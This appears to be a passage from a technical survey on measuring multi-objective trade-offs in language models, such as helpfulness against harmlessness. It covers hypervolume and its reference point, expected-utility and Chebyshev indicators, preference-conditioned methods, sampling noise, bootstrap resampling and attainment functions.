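On a curved frontier, the set of models that maximizes hypervolume is unevenly spaced. Auger, Bader and colleagues showed in *Hypervolume-based Multiobjective Optimization* that as the number of models grows, their density along the helpfulness axis becomes proportional to the square root of the frontier's steepness. On the frontier b = 1 − a², for example, an eighth of the models fall in the lowest quarter of the helpfulness range and 35% in the highest. When density is measured along the curve, it peaks where the frontier slopes at 45 degrees, which is why people say hypervolume favours "knees". But this rule depends on how the axes are scaled, because stretching an axis moves the 45-degree point on the plot but leaves the best set of models unchanged.

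Auger and colleagues also showed that on some frontiers, no finite reference point makes the set that maximises hypervolume include the end models. This disproved the common belief that a reference point slightly worse than the frontier's worst scores is always enough. One such frontier is a quarter circle through (0, 1) and (1, 0). Moving the end model from helpfulness 1 to 0.99 raises its harmlessness from 0 to 0.14, and for a small enough step, the hypervolume gained from harmlessness exceeds the hypervolume lost from helpfulness, however far away the reference point is. Real frontiers may well have this shape if a purely helpful model can become much safer while losing almost no helpfulness. In that case, a developer who maximises hypervolume with a fixed number of settings would leave out the purely helpful model.

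The reference point matters more with three objectives. Pang and Ishibuchi computed near-optimal sets for frontiers shaped like flat triangles. The reference point had little effect when each corner of the triangle was best on two objectives and worst on the third, but a large effect when each corner was best on one objective and worst on the other two, which is roughly what training one expert per objective would produce. In the second case, placing the reference point a tenth of the range beyond the worst scores spread the models over the whole triangle. Placing it a full range beyond put many models on the edges and few inside. With five objectives, a tenth of the range was too close for the models to cover the frontier.

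Even spacing is not always best with three objectives either. Shang and colleagues found uneven sets that beat an even grid on flat triangular frontiers. Ishibuchi and colleagues showed the same on curved frontiers with 45 solutions, where the even set looks better but has a lower hypervolume. Emmerich gives a more extreme example, in which nine models lie on the edges of a triangle and each scores 0 on at least one objective, so their hypervolume from the origin is 0 whatever they score on the other objectives.

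### Computing hypervolume

For n models and two objectives, sorting the models takes about n log n steps and adding up the rectangles' areas takes n more. With three objectives, an algorithm can sort the models by their third score and cut the volume into slices, one for each model. It multiplies each slice's area by its thickness and updates the area from one slice to the next, so the calculation still takes about n log n steps. With four objectives, the fastest program that Guerreiro and colleagues list takes about n² steps.

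The time needed to compute the hypervolume rises steeply with the number of objectives, d. For four or more objectives, the best known method takes about n^(d/3) steps for n points, ignoring logarithmic factors. When d is unrestricted, the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical puzzle. Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen (2018) explain in *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* that no exact algorithm can run in time polynomial in the number of objectives unless P = NP.

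This matters for optimisers that recompute the hypervolume of large sets thousands of times, but it should rarely be a problem when comparing families of language models. A crude exact method adds the volumes of the boxes, subtracts the overlaps of pairs, adds back the overlaps of triples, and so on. For eleven settings, this takes 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 terms, regardless of the number of objectives.

For larger problems, researchers often estimate hypervolume by Monte Carlo, drawing N random points in a box of volume V and multiplying V by the share p of points that the family dominates. The standard error is V√(p(1 − p)/N). For A and B in the unit square, 100 points give a standard error of about 0.05 for each family. If each family has its own random points, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07, as large as the difference itself. Using the same points for both lowers it to about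 0.04, and using 10,000 shared points lowers it to 0.004. Sampling error averages out over repeated estimates, but noise in the models' scores tends to push hypervolume upwards.

A single point's contribution to the hypervolume is harder to estimate. On five-objective triangular frontiers, *R2-based Hypervolume Contribution Approximation* (2018) found that Monte Carlo estimates were good when the reference point was at the frontier's worst scores but deteriorated sharply as it moved away. Subtracting one large hypervolume from another to get a contribution also loses numerical precision, so Guerreiro and colleagues advise using an algorithm that calculates the contribution directly.

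### Remedies and rivals

With two objectives, three numbers per family are enough to tell whether the choice of reference point affects the ranking. They are the family's hypervolume from the closest defensible reference point and its best score on each objective. If one family leads on all three, it also leads from every reference point further out, because the area added by moving the point outward depends only on the best scores. If the lead is split, as it is between A and B, a paper can report where the order flips.

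Some objectives have a worst possible value, though it can be far worse than anything a user would accept. *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024) uses 0 as the reference value for accuracies, since no accuracy can be lower. For a loss with no upper limit, it uses 0.5, close to the largest loss in the experiment. Reward-model scores also have no worst possible value, which makes the reference point harder to choose in most comparisons of trained assistants.

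Another remedy is to set the reference point using solutions that don't come from the methods being compared. *Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) and *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) both sample random solutions, keep the undominated ones, and place the reference point a tenth of their range below their worst scores. Adding a baseline then can't move the point, and weak methods are less likely to score zero. For language models, the checkpoint that all the methods start from might serve the same purpose. But random solutions can be so poor that the reference point is far from the frontier, which gives most of the weight to the frontier's ends.

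Publishing the reference point lets other researchers reproduce the hypervolume values, but the point may still be a poor choice. *Multi-Objective Hierarchical Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) publishes its reference points, most of which are set to the worst proposal by any method plus 1%. For one test problem, the reference point is more than 500 units from the ideal on each axis, while the frontier spans half a unit. The points between the frontier's ends therefore add less than a millionth of the hypervolume.

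*Preference-Driven Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization with Conditional Computation* (2025) gives a reference point and an ideal point for each problem, uses the same two points for all methods, and divides hypervolume by the volume of the box between them. This ratio is easier to read and to average over problems of different sizes. The ranking of two families can still flip when the reference point changes, because every family's hypervolume is divided by the same number. With an ideal point of (1, 1), A scores 0.48 and B scores 0.55 from a reference point of (0, 0), but A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.79 from (−1, −1). From (−10, −10) the ratios are 0.98 and 0.96, so a distant reference point also makes all methods look nearly perfect.

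Friedrich and colleagues compare hypervolume with the approximation ratio, which needs no reference point. The ratio is the smallest factor by which a family's scores would have to be multiplied for the family to cover the whole frontier. In their example, three models have a ratio of 1.25 and a hypervolume of 1.865 when the reference point is (0.5, 0.25). Moving the reference point to (0, 0) raises the hypervolume to 3.24 but doesn't change the ratio. For straight frontiers and one class of curved ones, they proved that among sets that include both ends of the frontier, the set with the highest hypervolume also has the best possible ratio. Calculating the ratio requires a known frontier and scores with a meaningful zero, and both are usually missing when the models are trained assistants.

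Weighted hypervolume counts some regions of score space more than others. Auger and colleagues define it as the integral of a positive weight function over the dominated region, and it remains compliant for any such function. Suppose area where both scores exceed 0.5 counts ten times as much as the rest. A has 0.01 of this area, under its middle model, and B has none. With the reference point at (0, 0), A's weighted hypervolume rises to 0.57, above B's 0.55. The weights also change which spacing is best, since quadrupling the weight in part of the frontier doubles the relative density of models there. Weighting makes the assumption about users explicit, but someone has to choose the weights, and a developer who wants a particular method to win could choose weights that favor it.

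The magnitude indicator gives extra credit for a family's best scores, so it favours the ends of the frontier more than hypervolume does. Emmerich worked out the best set of eight models under each indicator on a straight frontier that spans four units on each objective. The best set for magnitude includes both ends, while the best set for hypervolume, with the reference point at the frontier's worst scores, does not reach them. The nine edge models with zero hypervolume have a magnitude of 2.75. Emmerich notes that the bias towards the ends may be unwanted, and that magnitude takes more computation and lacks hypervolume's immediate probabilistic interpretation.

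Magnitude is the hypervolume measured from a reference point two units lower on each axis, divided by 2ᵈ for d objectives. With two objectives, lowering the reference point adds 2 × best helpfulness + 2 × best harmlessness + 4 to the area, and the total is divided by 4. So one hypervolume calculation is enough to find the magnitude, and the probabilistic reading still applies, with goals that start two units lower. Magnitude ranks A above B because the ranking flips in A's favor once the reference point is lowered by more than 0.35 units.

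The fixed distance of two units makes magnitude sensitive to scale in a way that hypervolume is not. A has the higher magnitude when scores are out of 1, but B leads by 22.75 to 22 when the same models are scored out of 10. Whether the best set includes the ends also depends on scale. On a straight frontier that spans ten units, five models would need a margin of 2.5 to include the ends, which is more than the fixed two, so the best five for magnitude leave them out.

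## Scores based on users' preferences

Choosing a reference point for hypervolume means guessing how low a score users will accept. The alternative is to state an assumption about users and score a family by what those users would get from it. Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues argued for this approach in multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms* (2015). They objected that researchers usually compared algorithms with measures that don't directly express a user's utility, which is a single number for how much the user values a given set of scores. Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) argued that researchers should use what they know about the user's utility to decide which set of policies to look for, instead of assuming that set must be the Pareto front.

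*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* criticizes hypervolume more specifically. It is unclear what a user gains when hypervolume rises by 0.07. Adding a model at the far end of the frontier can raise it a lot even if hardly anyone wants that model, while adding one close to existing models barely raises it even if many users would prefer the new one. Unsupported models also raise hypervolume, although they are useless to people whose preferences are weighted sums. When utility is measurable, as with revenue, the guide recommends comparing it directly.

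### Expected utility and maximum loss

When utility isn't measurable, Zintgraf and colleagues propose two substitutes. Expected utility is the average, over a distribution of users, of what each user gets from their favourite member of the family:

EU(X) = E_u [ max over x in X of u(x) ]

If users have linear preferences, a user's utility is u(x) = w · x, the weighted sum of the model's scores, so the distribution of users is a distribution of the weights w. The formula also assumes that users know every member's scores and that their utility depends on average scores. An average may not be enough for harmlessness, as with the coin flip between B's members.

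Maximum utility loss is the most that any user could lose by having only family X to choose from instead of the best possible set S*:

MUL(X) = max over u of [ max over s in S* of u(s) − max over x in X of u(x) ]

This needs a range of possible users but no probabilities. Since S* is usually unknown, the guide suggests pooling the final sets of all the algorithms in the comparison.

Take families A and B from the earlier example, with every weight w on helpfulness between 0 and 1 equally likely. A's users get 0.9 − 0.7w when w is below 3/7, 0.6 when it is between 3/7 and 4/7, and 0.2 + 0.7w above that. B's users get whichever is larger of 0.8 − 0.3w and 0.5 + 0.3w. Averaging over w, and comparing each family with the pool of both, gives:

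| Measure | A | B | Better family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.729 | 0.725 | A |
| Utility of the worst-served user | 0.60 | 0.65 | B |
| Maximum loss against the pooled set | 0.071 | 0.100 | A |

B is better for the half of users with w between 0.25 and 0.75, and A is better for the other half. A's average lead among its users is 0.050 and B's is 0.043, so A has a slightly higher expected utility. Both families give their lowest utility to users with balanced preferences, though B gives these users more than A does. A is furthest behind B at w = 3/7 and w = 4/7, but this gap is smaller than B's largest gap, which is for users who care about only one objective and get 0.8 from B instead of 0.9 from A.

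Expected utility needs no reference point. Adding a constant to every harmlessness score raises a given user's utility by the same amount in both families, so the difference in expected utility and the maximum loss don't change. This is useful for reward-model scores, which have no natural zero. The same shift can change which family gives its worst-served user the higher utility. Adding 1 to every harmlessness score changes that utility to 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, which reverses their order.

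Maximum loss has a different weakness because it depends on which other families are in the pool. Adding a third family with a single model at (0.75, 0.75) raises A's maximum loss to 0.150 but leaves B's at 0.100, which puts B ahead.

The additive epsilon indicator gives an upper limit on this loss. If every model in the pool is at most ε better on each objective than some member of X, no user with linear preferences can lose more than ε. The shifts calculated earlier set this limit at 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B. B's maximum loss equals its limit, while A's is far below. The indicator ranks B first because it also accounts for users with nonlinear preferences, such as someone who needs a harmlessness score of at least 0.8 and then wants as much helpfulness as possible.

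In *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022) consider epsilon highly pessimistic, because one badly covered point is enough for a bad score. They add a version that averages the shortfalls over all the frontier points, which gives A 0.08 and B 0.06 on their joint frontier. This assumes that each frontier point is equally likely to be a user's favourite, which is false for users with linear preferences, because none of them has (0.6, 0.6) as a favourite.

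### The R2 family

Expected utility with linear weights belongs to a larger class of indicators, the R2 utilities, which *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* defines as

U(X) = E_θ [ max over x in X of s_θ(x) ]

Here s_θ is a scalarisation, a rule that turns a score vector into one number, and θ contains the rule's settings, such as the preference weights. Hypervolume also belongs to this class, so choosing between hypervolume and expected utility means choosing between two descriptions of users.

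Another common rule is the Chebyshev scalarisation, which judges a model by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point v:

s(x) = − max over i of wᵢ(vᵢ − xᵢ)

With v = (1, 1) and equal weights, the model at (0.6, 0.6) scores −0.20 and both members of B score −0.25. So a Chebyshev user can prefer the unsupported model, which no linear user would choose from the pooled set.

This affects Pareto compliance. Adding (0.6, 0.6) to B improves the family by dominance, but B's linear expected utility stays at 0.725, so the linear version is only weakly compliant. With uniform weights, the Chebyshev version rises from −0.182 to −0.179. For any frontier member x, setting each weight in proportion to 1/(vᵢ − xᵢ) makes x's weighted shortfalls equal, so another model can match x only if it is at least as good on every objective. Every distinct frontier member is therefore the best choice for some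 range of weights, and the Chebyshev version is compliant as long as v exceeds every model on every objective and the distribution covers all the weights.

The choice of ideal point can decide which family wins, as the choice of reference point can. With v = (1, 1), A scores −0.178 and B scores −0.182, so A is ahead. With v = (0.95, 0.95), which still exceeds every score in both families, B is ahead, with −0.150 to A's −0.154.

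### What users get when they ask

All these measures let users inspect the whole family before choosing. Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, call this the a posteriori setting. An assistant that reads preference weights from its prompt works differently, because the user states the weights and gets whatever the model returns. If x(w) is the score vector of the model returned for request w, the average utility is

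EU_requested = E_w [ w · x(w) ]

Both quantities are called "expected utility". *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) defines the "expected utility metric" by what the policy returns for the requested weights. It cites Zintgraf and colleagues and the practical guide, but in the guide's formula the user picks the best member. For the same set of members and the same weights, the requested version can't be higher than the best-choice version. The difference is the utility users lose because the model follows their requests badly.

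Suppose an adjustable model's settings are the three members of family A, but it gives users who want harmlessness the most helpful setting and users who want helpfulness the most harmless one. Users who want a balance still get (0.6, 0.6). The set of points is the same, so best-choice expected utility is still 0.729 and hypervolume from (0, 0) is still 0.48, but requested expected utility falls to 0.386.

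Hypervolume misses this failure because its formula uses only the points, with no record of which request produced which point. It also gives no penalty for dominated outputs, so a model can score well if a few requests give excellent results and most give poor ones. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, built a benchmark in which a policy divides a city's resources among competing demands according to requested weights, and they added two measures to hypervolume:

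- The proportion of non-dominated solutions is the share of the policy's outputs, over an even grid of requests, that none of its other outputs dominates.
- The ordering score measures whether an objective's score rises with the weight on it. The researchers raise one weight from 0 to 1 in steps and calculate the rank correlation between the order of the requests and the resulting scores. They rescale the correlation to run from 0 to 1 and average it over objectives and repeated samples.

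A random ordering would score about 0.5, and the reversed version of family A would score 0.

On one problem, a method called Pareto Set Learning had a normalised hypervolume of 0.924 and Jiang and colleagues' baseline had 0.898, a difference well within the variation between training runs. But only 27% of Pareto Set Learning's outputs were non-dominated, compared with 86% of the baseline's, and its ordering score was 0.65 to the baseline's 0.92. On a larger problem with 100 demands, replacing a plain neural network with a graph network produced much better allocations and more than quadrupled hypervolume. But the ordering score fell from 0.82 to 0.54, barely better than chance, so a user could hardly steer the graph network towards the allocation they wanted.

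Neither measure is enough alone. A model that gives every user the same output has no dominated outputs, so its proportion is 1, the best possible. The ordering score depends only on ranks, so a model whose harmlessness rises by just 0.001 over the whole range of weights can get a perfect score. Requested expected utility accounts for the size of the change, but Jiang and colleagues point out that expected utility also depends on the scale of each objective and the choice of scalarisation.

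Bonin and colleagues provide evidence that offering varied tradeoffs is different from serving users well. They studied a training shortcut that replaces the weights an agent was asked to follow with the tradeoff it actually achieved. In simulated control tasks, the shortcut harmed 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and task and helped one. They tried two measures of the damage:

- Effective coverage counts the distinct tradeoffs a family offers, adjusted for how much of the weight range each one serves best. It is 2.7 for family A and 2 for family B.
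- Abandoned preference mass is the share of weights at which utility falls below 90% of a baseline's.

Abandoned mass tracked the change in expected utility much more closely than effective coverage did, with rank correlations of −0.73 and 0.40 respectively. In one badly harmed case, the policy kept its variety but fell below the 90% line at every weighting. The 90% threshold needs scores with a meaningful zero, though, so the measure would not transfer easily to reward models. Bonin and colleagues also describe expected utility as a function of the saved frontiers. A frontier alone doesn't show which request produced each point, so it is unclear which version of expected utility their results use.

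### Panacea on Reddit summaries

In the summarisation test by Lee and colleagues, Panacea came last by hypervolume but first by average weighted score, which shows how far these measures can disagree on real models. They trained LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with five methods: MAESTRO, RiC, Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups and Panacea. Bone Soups is a variant of Rewarded Soups whose experts each train on a mixture of rewards, and Panacea puts the preference weights into the network's layers instead of the prompt. The models summarised about 2,000 Reddit posts in at most 128 tokens each. A reward model scored each summary's quality, and a classifier scored its faithfulness to the post. They requested eleven weightings from each method, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

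The reference point for hypervolume lies below the worst scores of any method by a tenth of the range. The "inner product" is requested expected utility with equal weight on the eleven requests. The minimum return is the weighted score at the worst-served request, and the preference gap is the difference between the best-served and worst-served requests.

| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Minimum return | Preference gap |
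|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 1.478 | 0.604 | −0.282 | 2.153 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 | 0.645 | −0.184 | 2.256 |
| RiC | 1.321 | 0.331 | −0.244 | 1.324 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.923 | 0.329 | −0.274 | 1.958 |
| Panacea | 0.790 | 0.670 | −0.618 | 3.139 |

Panacea leads Bone Soups by 0.025 on the average weighted score, but the standard deviations across seeds are 0.015 and 0.024, so it's uncertain which ranks first. The measures disagree either way, because Rewarded Soups has a higher hypervolume than Panacea but less than half its average weighted score.

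The last two columns suggest why. Adding the gap to the minimum return gives each method's score on the request it serves best. Panacea's is 2.52, and the next highest is Bone Soups' at 2.07. Panacea therefore serves some users better than any other method does and others worse, probably because its outputs are strong on one objective and weak on the other. Users who care mainly about the strong objective get high weighted scores, but the outputs cover only a thin strip of score space.

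Lee and colleagues prove that an average can favour such a model. If a change in training raises utility by Δ for 90% of weights and lowers it by Δ for the remaining 10%, where it was already no higher than elsewhere, the average rises by 0.8Δ while the minimum falls by Δ. Panacea's training maximises an average over a fixed distribution of weights, while MAESTRO's concentrates on the weights for which the model currently performs worst. The summarisation results fit this difference, but the dialogue results don't. On BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions, Panacea has the lowest average of the five methods on both pairs of objectives, and MAESTRO is first on all four measures.

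Lee and colleagues warn that a small preference gap, which looks like fair treatment of different users, can also mean that the model ignores their preferences. A model that returns (0.6, 0.6) for every request has a gap of 0, while Family A has a gap of 0.3 when each user gets their favourite member. Both have a minimum return of 0.6, so the model that ignores requests looks better on these two measures, although its requested expected utility is 0.6 and A's is 0.729. On the BeaverTails test of harmlessness against helpfulness, MAESTRO and Panacea have similar gaps (1.161 and 1.245) but very different average weighted scores (1.320 and 0.766).

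A large gap doesn't prove that a model follows requests either, since a model that always returns (0.9, 0.2) has a gap of 0.7. Adding a constant to one reward model's scores also changes the gap, so comparing gaps across pairs of objectives means little.

### Choosing the weights

Linear expected utility can undervalue the middle of a frontier. On the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), a family with only the two end models has an expected utility of 0.75. Adding nine models between them on the line raises the hypervolume but leaves expected utility at 0.75. That is correct for users whose preferences are weighted sums. For users with minimum requirements, the Chebyshev version or the share of users whose requirements the family meets would be a better measure.

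The distribution of weights is harder to defend, because researchers rarely know it. The practical guide acknowledges that expected utility requires a good prior over users. If users' weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75 instead of between 0 and 1, B scores 0.688 and A scores 0.645. With the usual grid of eleven weights, A scores 0.745 and B scores 0.732. A's lead is then 0.014 instead of 0.004, because two of the eleven weights belong to users who care about only one objective.

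With two objectives, researchers can avoid choosing a distribution by plotting each family's utility against w. For A and B, the plot would show that B has higher utility when w is between 0.25 and 0.75, and A has higher utility elsewhere. Readers could then apply their own assumptions about who the users are. With more objectives, it seems sensible to report expected utility under several distributions and say whether the ranking changes.

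The scales of the scores also determine what "equal weights" means. If a researcher doubles every harmlessness score, a user with equal weights chooses the model from family A that originally scored (0.2, 0.9) instead of the one that scored (0.6, 0.6). Equal weights on the new scale are equivalent to weights of 1/3 on helpfulness and 2/3 on harmlessness on the old one. *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* notes that researchers commonly rescale each objective to run from 0 to 1 for this reason. But if the endpoints come from the models in the study, adding a weak baseline changes the scale and therefore what the weights mean.

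Lee and colleagues calculate their average weighted scores from raw rewards. For humour and helpfulness, they add the output of a humour classifier to the output of a reward model trained on human preferences, though there is no reason to value one unit of each equally. Choosing weights is easier when the objectives have prices. The practical guide gives the example of goods traded on an open market, where utility is linear and the weights are the prices. Similarly, a company that values a correct answer at ten cents can weigh accuracy against the cost of a model. For helpfulness and harmlessness, researchers would have to find out how much of one users would give up for the other, on the scale of the reward models they use.

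## Sampling noise and confidence in the frontier

Researchers estimate every score from a limited number of prompts, responses and training runs, so a measured frontier is partly a product of chance. Suppose a researcher scores ten copies of one model on two objectives, with continuous noise that is independent across copies and objectives. The copies are equally good, but on average 2.93 of them will appear on the frontier and the rest will look dominated.

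To see why, we can sort the copies from highest to lowest measured helpfulness. The first is always on the frontier. The second is on it only if it scores higher on harmlessness than the first, which has probability 1/2. The kth copy needs the highest harmlessness score of the first k, which has probability 1/k. The expected number of copies on the frontier is therefore 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10, or about 2.93. Frontier points always slope downwards, so a plot of these copies would look like a tradeoff.

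The average number that appear on the frontier grows slowly with the number of copies (it is 5.19 for a hundred copies on two objectives) but quickly with the number of objectives. For ten copies, it is 5.06 on three objectives and 8.94 on six. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) gives the growth rate for n random points and d objectives as (ln n)^(d−1)/(d−1)!. It also proves that, for large n, few if any points are dominated once d is well above 2.885 ln n, which is about 6.6 for ten models. So if a study of six or seven qualities finds nearly every model on the frontier, that is only weak evidence that the models have different strengths.

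Noise can also make a frontier look as if it curves inward. *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (2011) proves that when many points are drawn uniformly at random from a square, between a half and five sixths of the frontier members are supported on average. The share is near 0.7 in its simulations. The other members look like compromises that no weighted sum would find, but here they arise by chance.

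Errors on two objectives are often not independent. Suppose two models are identical, and the two objectives disagree about which has the higher average score as often as Lee and colleagues' harmlessness and helpfulness reward models disagreed about which of two responses was better. Both models would then be on the frontier 74% of the time, compared with 50% if the noise were independent.

### Choosing and scoring on the same data

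Noise also affects the measured size of the frontier. Suppose copies of one model each have a true score of 0.5 on both objectives, and each measured score is uniformly distributed between 0.45 and 0.55. This has the same standard deviation, 0.029, as an average over 300 yes-or-no prompts. From a reference point of (0, 0), the true hypervolume is 0.25. The measured hypervolume averages 0.25 for one copy, 0.275 for three and 0.292 for ten. A method with ten settings would therefore seem better than one with three, even if all the settings were the same model.

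Noise tends to inflate measured hypervolume because the undominated points are the ones with the luckiest errors, and hypervolume is calculated from those same scores. The inflation comes mostly from models that are nearly tied. If a family's settings are far enough apart that noise can't change their order or make one dominate another, and the errors are independent, the average measured hypervolume equals the true one. Measured hypervolume can be too low when a model's errors on the two objectives tend to go in opposite directions.

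Best-choice expected utility has a more consistent bias. The average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages, so if each score is right on average, the measured utility of a user's favourite is, on average, either right or too high. In the example, a user who cares only about helpfulness would seem to get a utility of 0.541 from the ten copies.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured this kind of effect on real models. They cut a model's chain of reasoning at many places, generated 16 answers from each cutoff, and compared the best cutoff with the full chain. The best cutoff was 9.03 percentage points more accurate on average. With only 4 of the 16 answers, the gap rose to 11.07 points, because noisier estimates have higher maxima.

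Guan and colleagues chose and scored the stopping points on the same answers, so their frontiers of accuracy against reasoning length probably have the same bias. One frontier uses the best token limit for each question and reaches about 76% accuracy, while another uses the best stopping point for each chain and reaches about 81%. The first choice averages 256 answers per option and the second only 16, so some of the five-point difference is probably luck.

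One remedy is to select the frontier members on half of the prompts and score them on the other half. In the example, each half has 150 prompts, so the noise is √2 times as wide. Selecting and scoring on the same half gives an average hypervolume of 0.309, while scoring on the other half gives 0.281. The new scores are right on average for each selected copy, but hypervolume is still computed from the best of them, so part of the inflation remains.

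With expected utility, the researcher can remove all the upward bias by using the first half to decide which model each user gets, then averaging those users' utilities on the second half. For the ten copies this gives 0.5, the correct value. For real families the estimate may be slightly too low, since some users will get a model that isn't their true favourite. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the prompts.

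### Prompts, responses, judges and training runs

A score can vary because the researcher drew different prompts, because the model sampled a different response, because the judge gave a different verdict on the same response, or because another training run produced a different model. If s training runs each answer the same m prompts k times, and the judge grades each response j times, the variance of the average score is roughly

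σ²(run)/s + σ²(prompt)/m + σ²(response)/(smk) + σ²(judge)/(smkj)

This assumes the four sources are independent. Grading every response ten times reduces only the last term, and adding more prompts doesn't reduce the first.

Counting every response as a separate piece of evidence can make a confidence interval far too narrow. In the study by Guan and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B answered 90 problems from the AIME mathematics competition 16 times each and was right 75% of the time. Treating the 1,440 answers as independent would give a 95% interval of about ±2.2 points. Guan and colleagues resampled problems as well as answers and got an interval of 68.4% to 81.4%, almost three times as wide.

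Which sources of noise matter depends on the claim. A company choosing between two released models can ignore variation between training runs. A paper claiming that one training method beats another needs several runs of each, because a difference between single runs could be due to chance.

### Resampling the prompts

The paired bootstrap estimates how much a comparison depends on the particular prompts. The researcher draws m prompts with replacement from the original m, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and uses the same draw for every model. The researcher then recalculates the scores, the frontier and any indicator, and repeats the whole process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results serves as an interval.

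Testing all models on the same sample of prompts makes their differences less noisy, because some prompts are hard for every model. Suppose two models' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, with a correlation of 0.8. With 300 prompts per model, the standard error of their difference is 0.018 if they share the same prompts and 0.041 if each model gets a separate sample.

Guan and colleagues added a second stage to the bootstrap, resampling the reasoning chains within each chosen question, and recomputed the best frontier in each of 10,000 repetitions. Their 95% bands apply to each token budget separately, so the chance that the whole frontier lies inside the band can be lower than 95%. They kept the 16 answers at each stopping point fixed, so the bands leave out the noise in those answers. The bootstrap also doesn't remove selection bias, because each repetition picks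 the frontier and scores it on the same resampled data.

A model's frontier membership frequency is the share of resamples in which it is on the frontier. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, calculated this for versions of Qwen3-8B that other methods had modified to reason more briefly. In one comparison, the tradeoff was between reasoning length and refusals on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The models on the original frontier had high membership frequencies, but that exact frontier recurred in only 30.8% of 10,000 resamples because nearby models sometimes joined it. For example, if two models outside the frontier each independently joined it in 45% of resamples, the original frontier would recur only about 30% of the time, even if none of its members ever left.

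Near-ties make it unsafe to read a frequency of 95% as a 95% chance that the model is truly on the frontier. In the HarmBench results, the refusal scores of the TokenSkip and DPO versions differ by one prompt in 400. In the extreme case, two models are identical and have independent noise on two objectives. Either model's frequency is then about 1 − U₁U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. This frequency exceeds 95% in about 20% of experiments and falls below 50% in about 15%. Adding prompts doesn't help, because the differences between the measured scores shrink as fast as the standard errors.

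A Bayesian measure has a similar weakness. In *Bayesian Anytime Pareto Set Identification for Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits*, Saerens, Silue and colleagues (2026) remove the options on the estimated frontier, find the frontier of those that remain, and average the overlap between the probability distributions of the two frontiers' scores. Low overlap is meant to indicate high confidence, and in six of eight test problems overlap strongly tracked the estimated frontier's accuracy. In another test problem, a single option was truly best, but a close rival also stayed on the estimated frontier. The overlap calculation compared both with weaker options further away, so uncertainty looked low even though the estimated frontier was wrong.

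It seems better to report the differences between near-tied models along with the frequencies. A researcher could also choose a margin too small for users to notice and treat models that differ by less than that as tied.

### Repeated training runs

Each training run of a method produces its own family, and averaging these families can mislead. If a setting scores (0.9, 0.2) in one run and (0.2, 0.9) in another, the average is (0.55, 0.55), a compromise that neither run produced. Grunert da Fonseca, Fonseca and Hall warn in *Inferential performance assessment of stochastic optimisers and the attainment function* (2001) that such an average can lie beyond the best achievable frontier.

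They instead describe a method by its attainment function. For a goal z, a minimum score on each objective, this is

α(z) = probability that a run produces at least one model x with xᵢ ≥ zᵢ on every objective i

The natural estimate is the share of runs that reach the goal. Suppose three runs of one method produce family A from the earlier example, family B, and a family C with a single model at (0.7, 0.7). All three reach the goal (0.5, 0.5), A and C reach (0.6, 0.6), and only B reaches (0.8, 0.4). The estimates for these goals are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, respectively.

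*On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers* (Fonseca and Fleming, 1996) defines the median attainment surface as the boundary of the goals that a method reaches in half of its runs. With three runs, the surface is the boundary of the goals that at least two runs reach. Its corners are (0.2, 0.8), (0.5, 0.7), (0.6, 0.6), (0.7, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2).

No run reaches all of these corners. A misses (0.5, 0.7), B misses (0.6, 0.6) and C misses (0.2, 0.8). The probabilities on the surface apply to one goal at a time, which Fonseca and Fleming call the main limitation of their approach. A developer who needs several compromises from the same run can't use the surface to find the probability of getting them all.

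A run's hypervolume is the area of the goals it reaches, so the average over runs weights each goal by the share of runs that reach it. Average hypervolume is therefore the integral of the attainment function over all goals better than the reference point. With a reference point of (0, 0), the three runs have hypervolumes of 0.48, 0.55 and 0.49, which average 0.507. The area under the median surface is 0.50. The average alone doesn't show which goals the method reaches reliably. Unlike hypervolume, the attainment function depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing rescaling of an objective leaves the probability of reaching each goal unchanged.

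To compare two methods, Fonseca and Fleming pool the runs from both, draw the joint median surface, and test at points along it whether one method gets past it more often than the other. They ran two genetic algorithms 21 times each on a control-engineering problem. At the 95% level, the algorithm designed to spread out its solutions was better at the ends of the frontier and worse in the middle, but the difference in the middle was not significant at the 99% level. Running many tests along one surface will produce some false positives, and neighbouring tests are not independent.

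Studies of trained language models rarely include 21 runs. With five runs, if a method's true probability of reaching a goal is 0.5, the estimate of that probability has a standard error of 0.22, so the median surface is only a rough guide.

### Finding the frontier with fewer comparisons

Researchers usually collect the same amount of data on every model, even though some models are obviously dominated and others are close calls. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) presents an algorithm, VB-EGE, that directs human comparisons to the close calls. In each comparison, a person sees two models' responses to a prompt and picks the better one on a single objective, such as code or mathematics.

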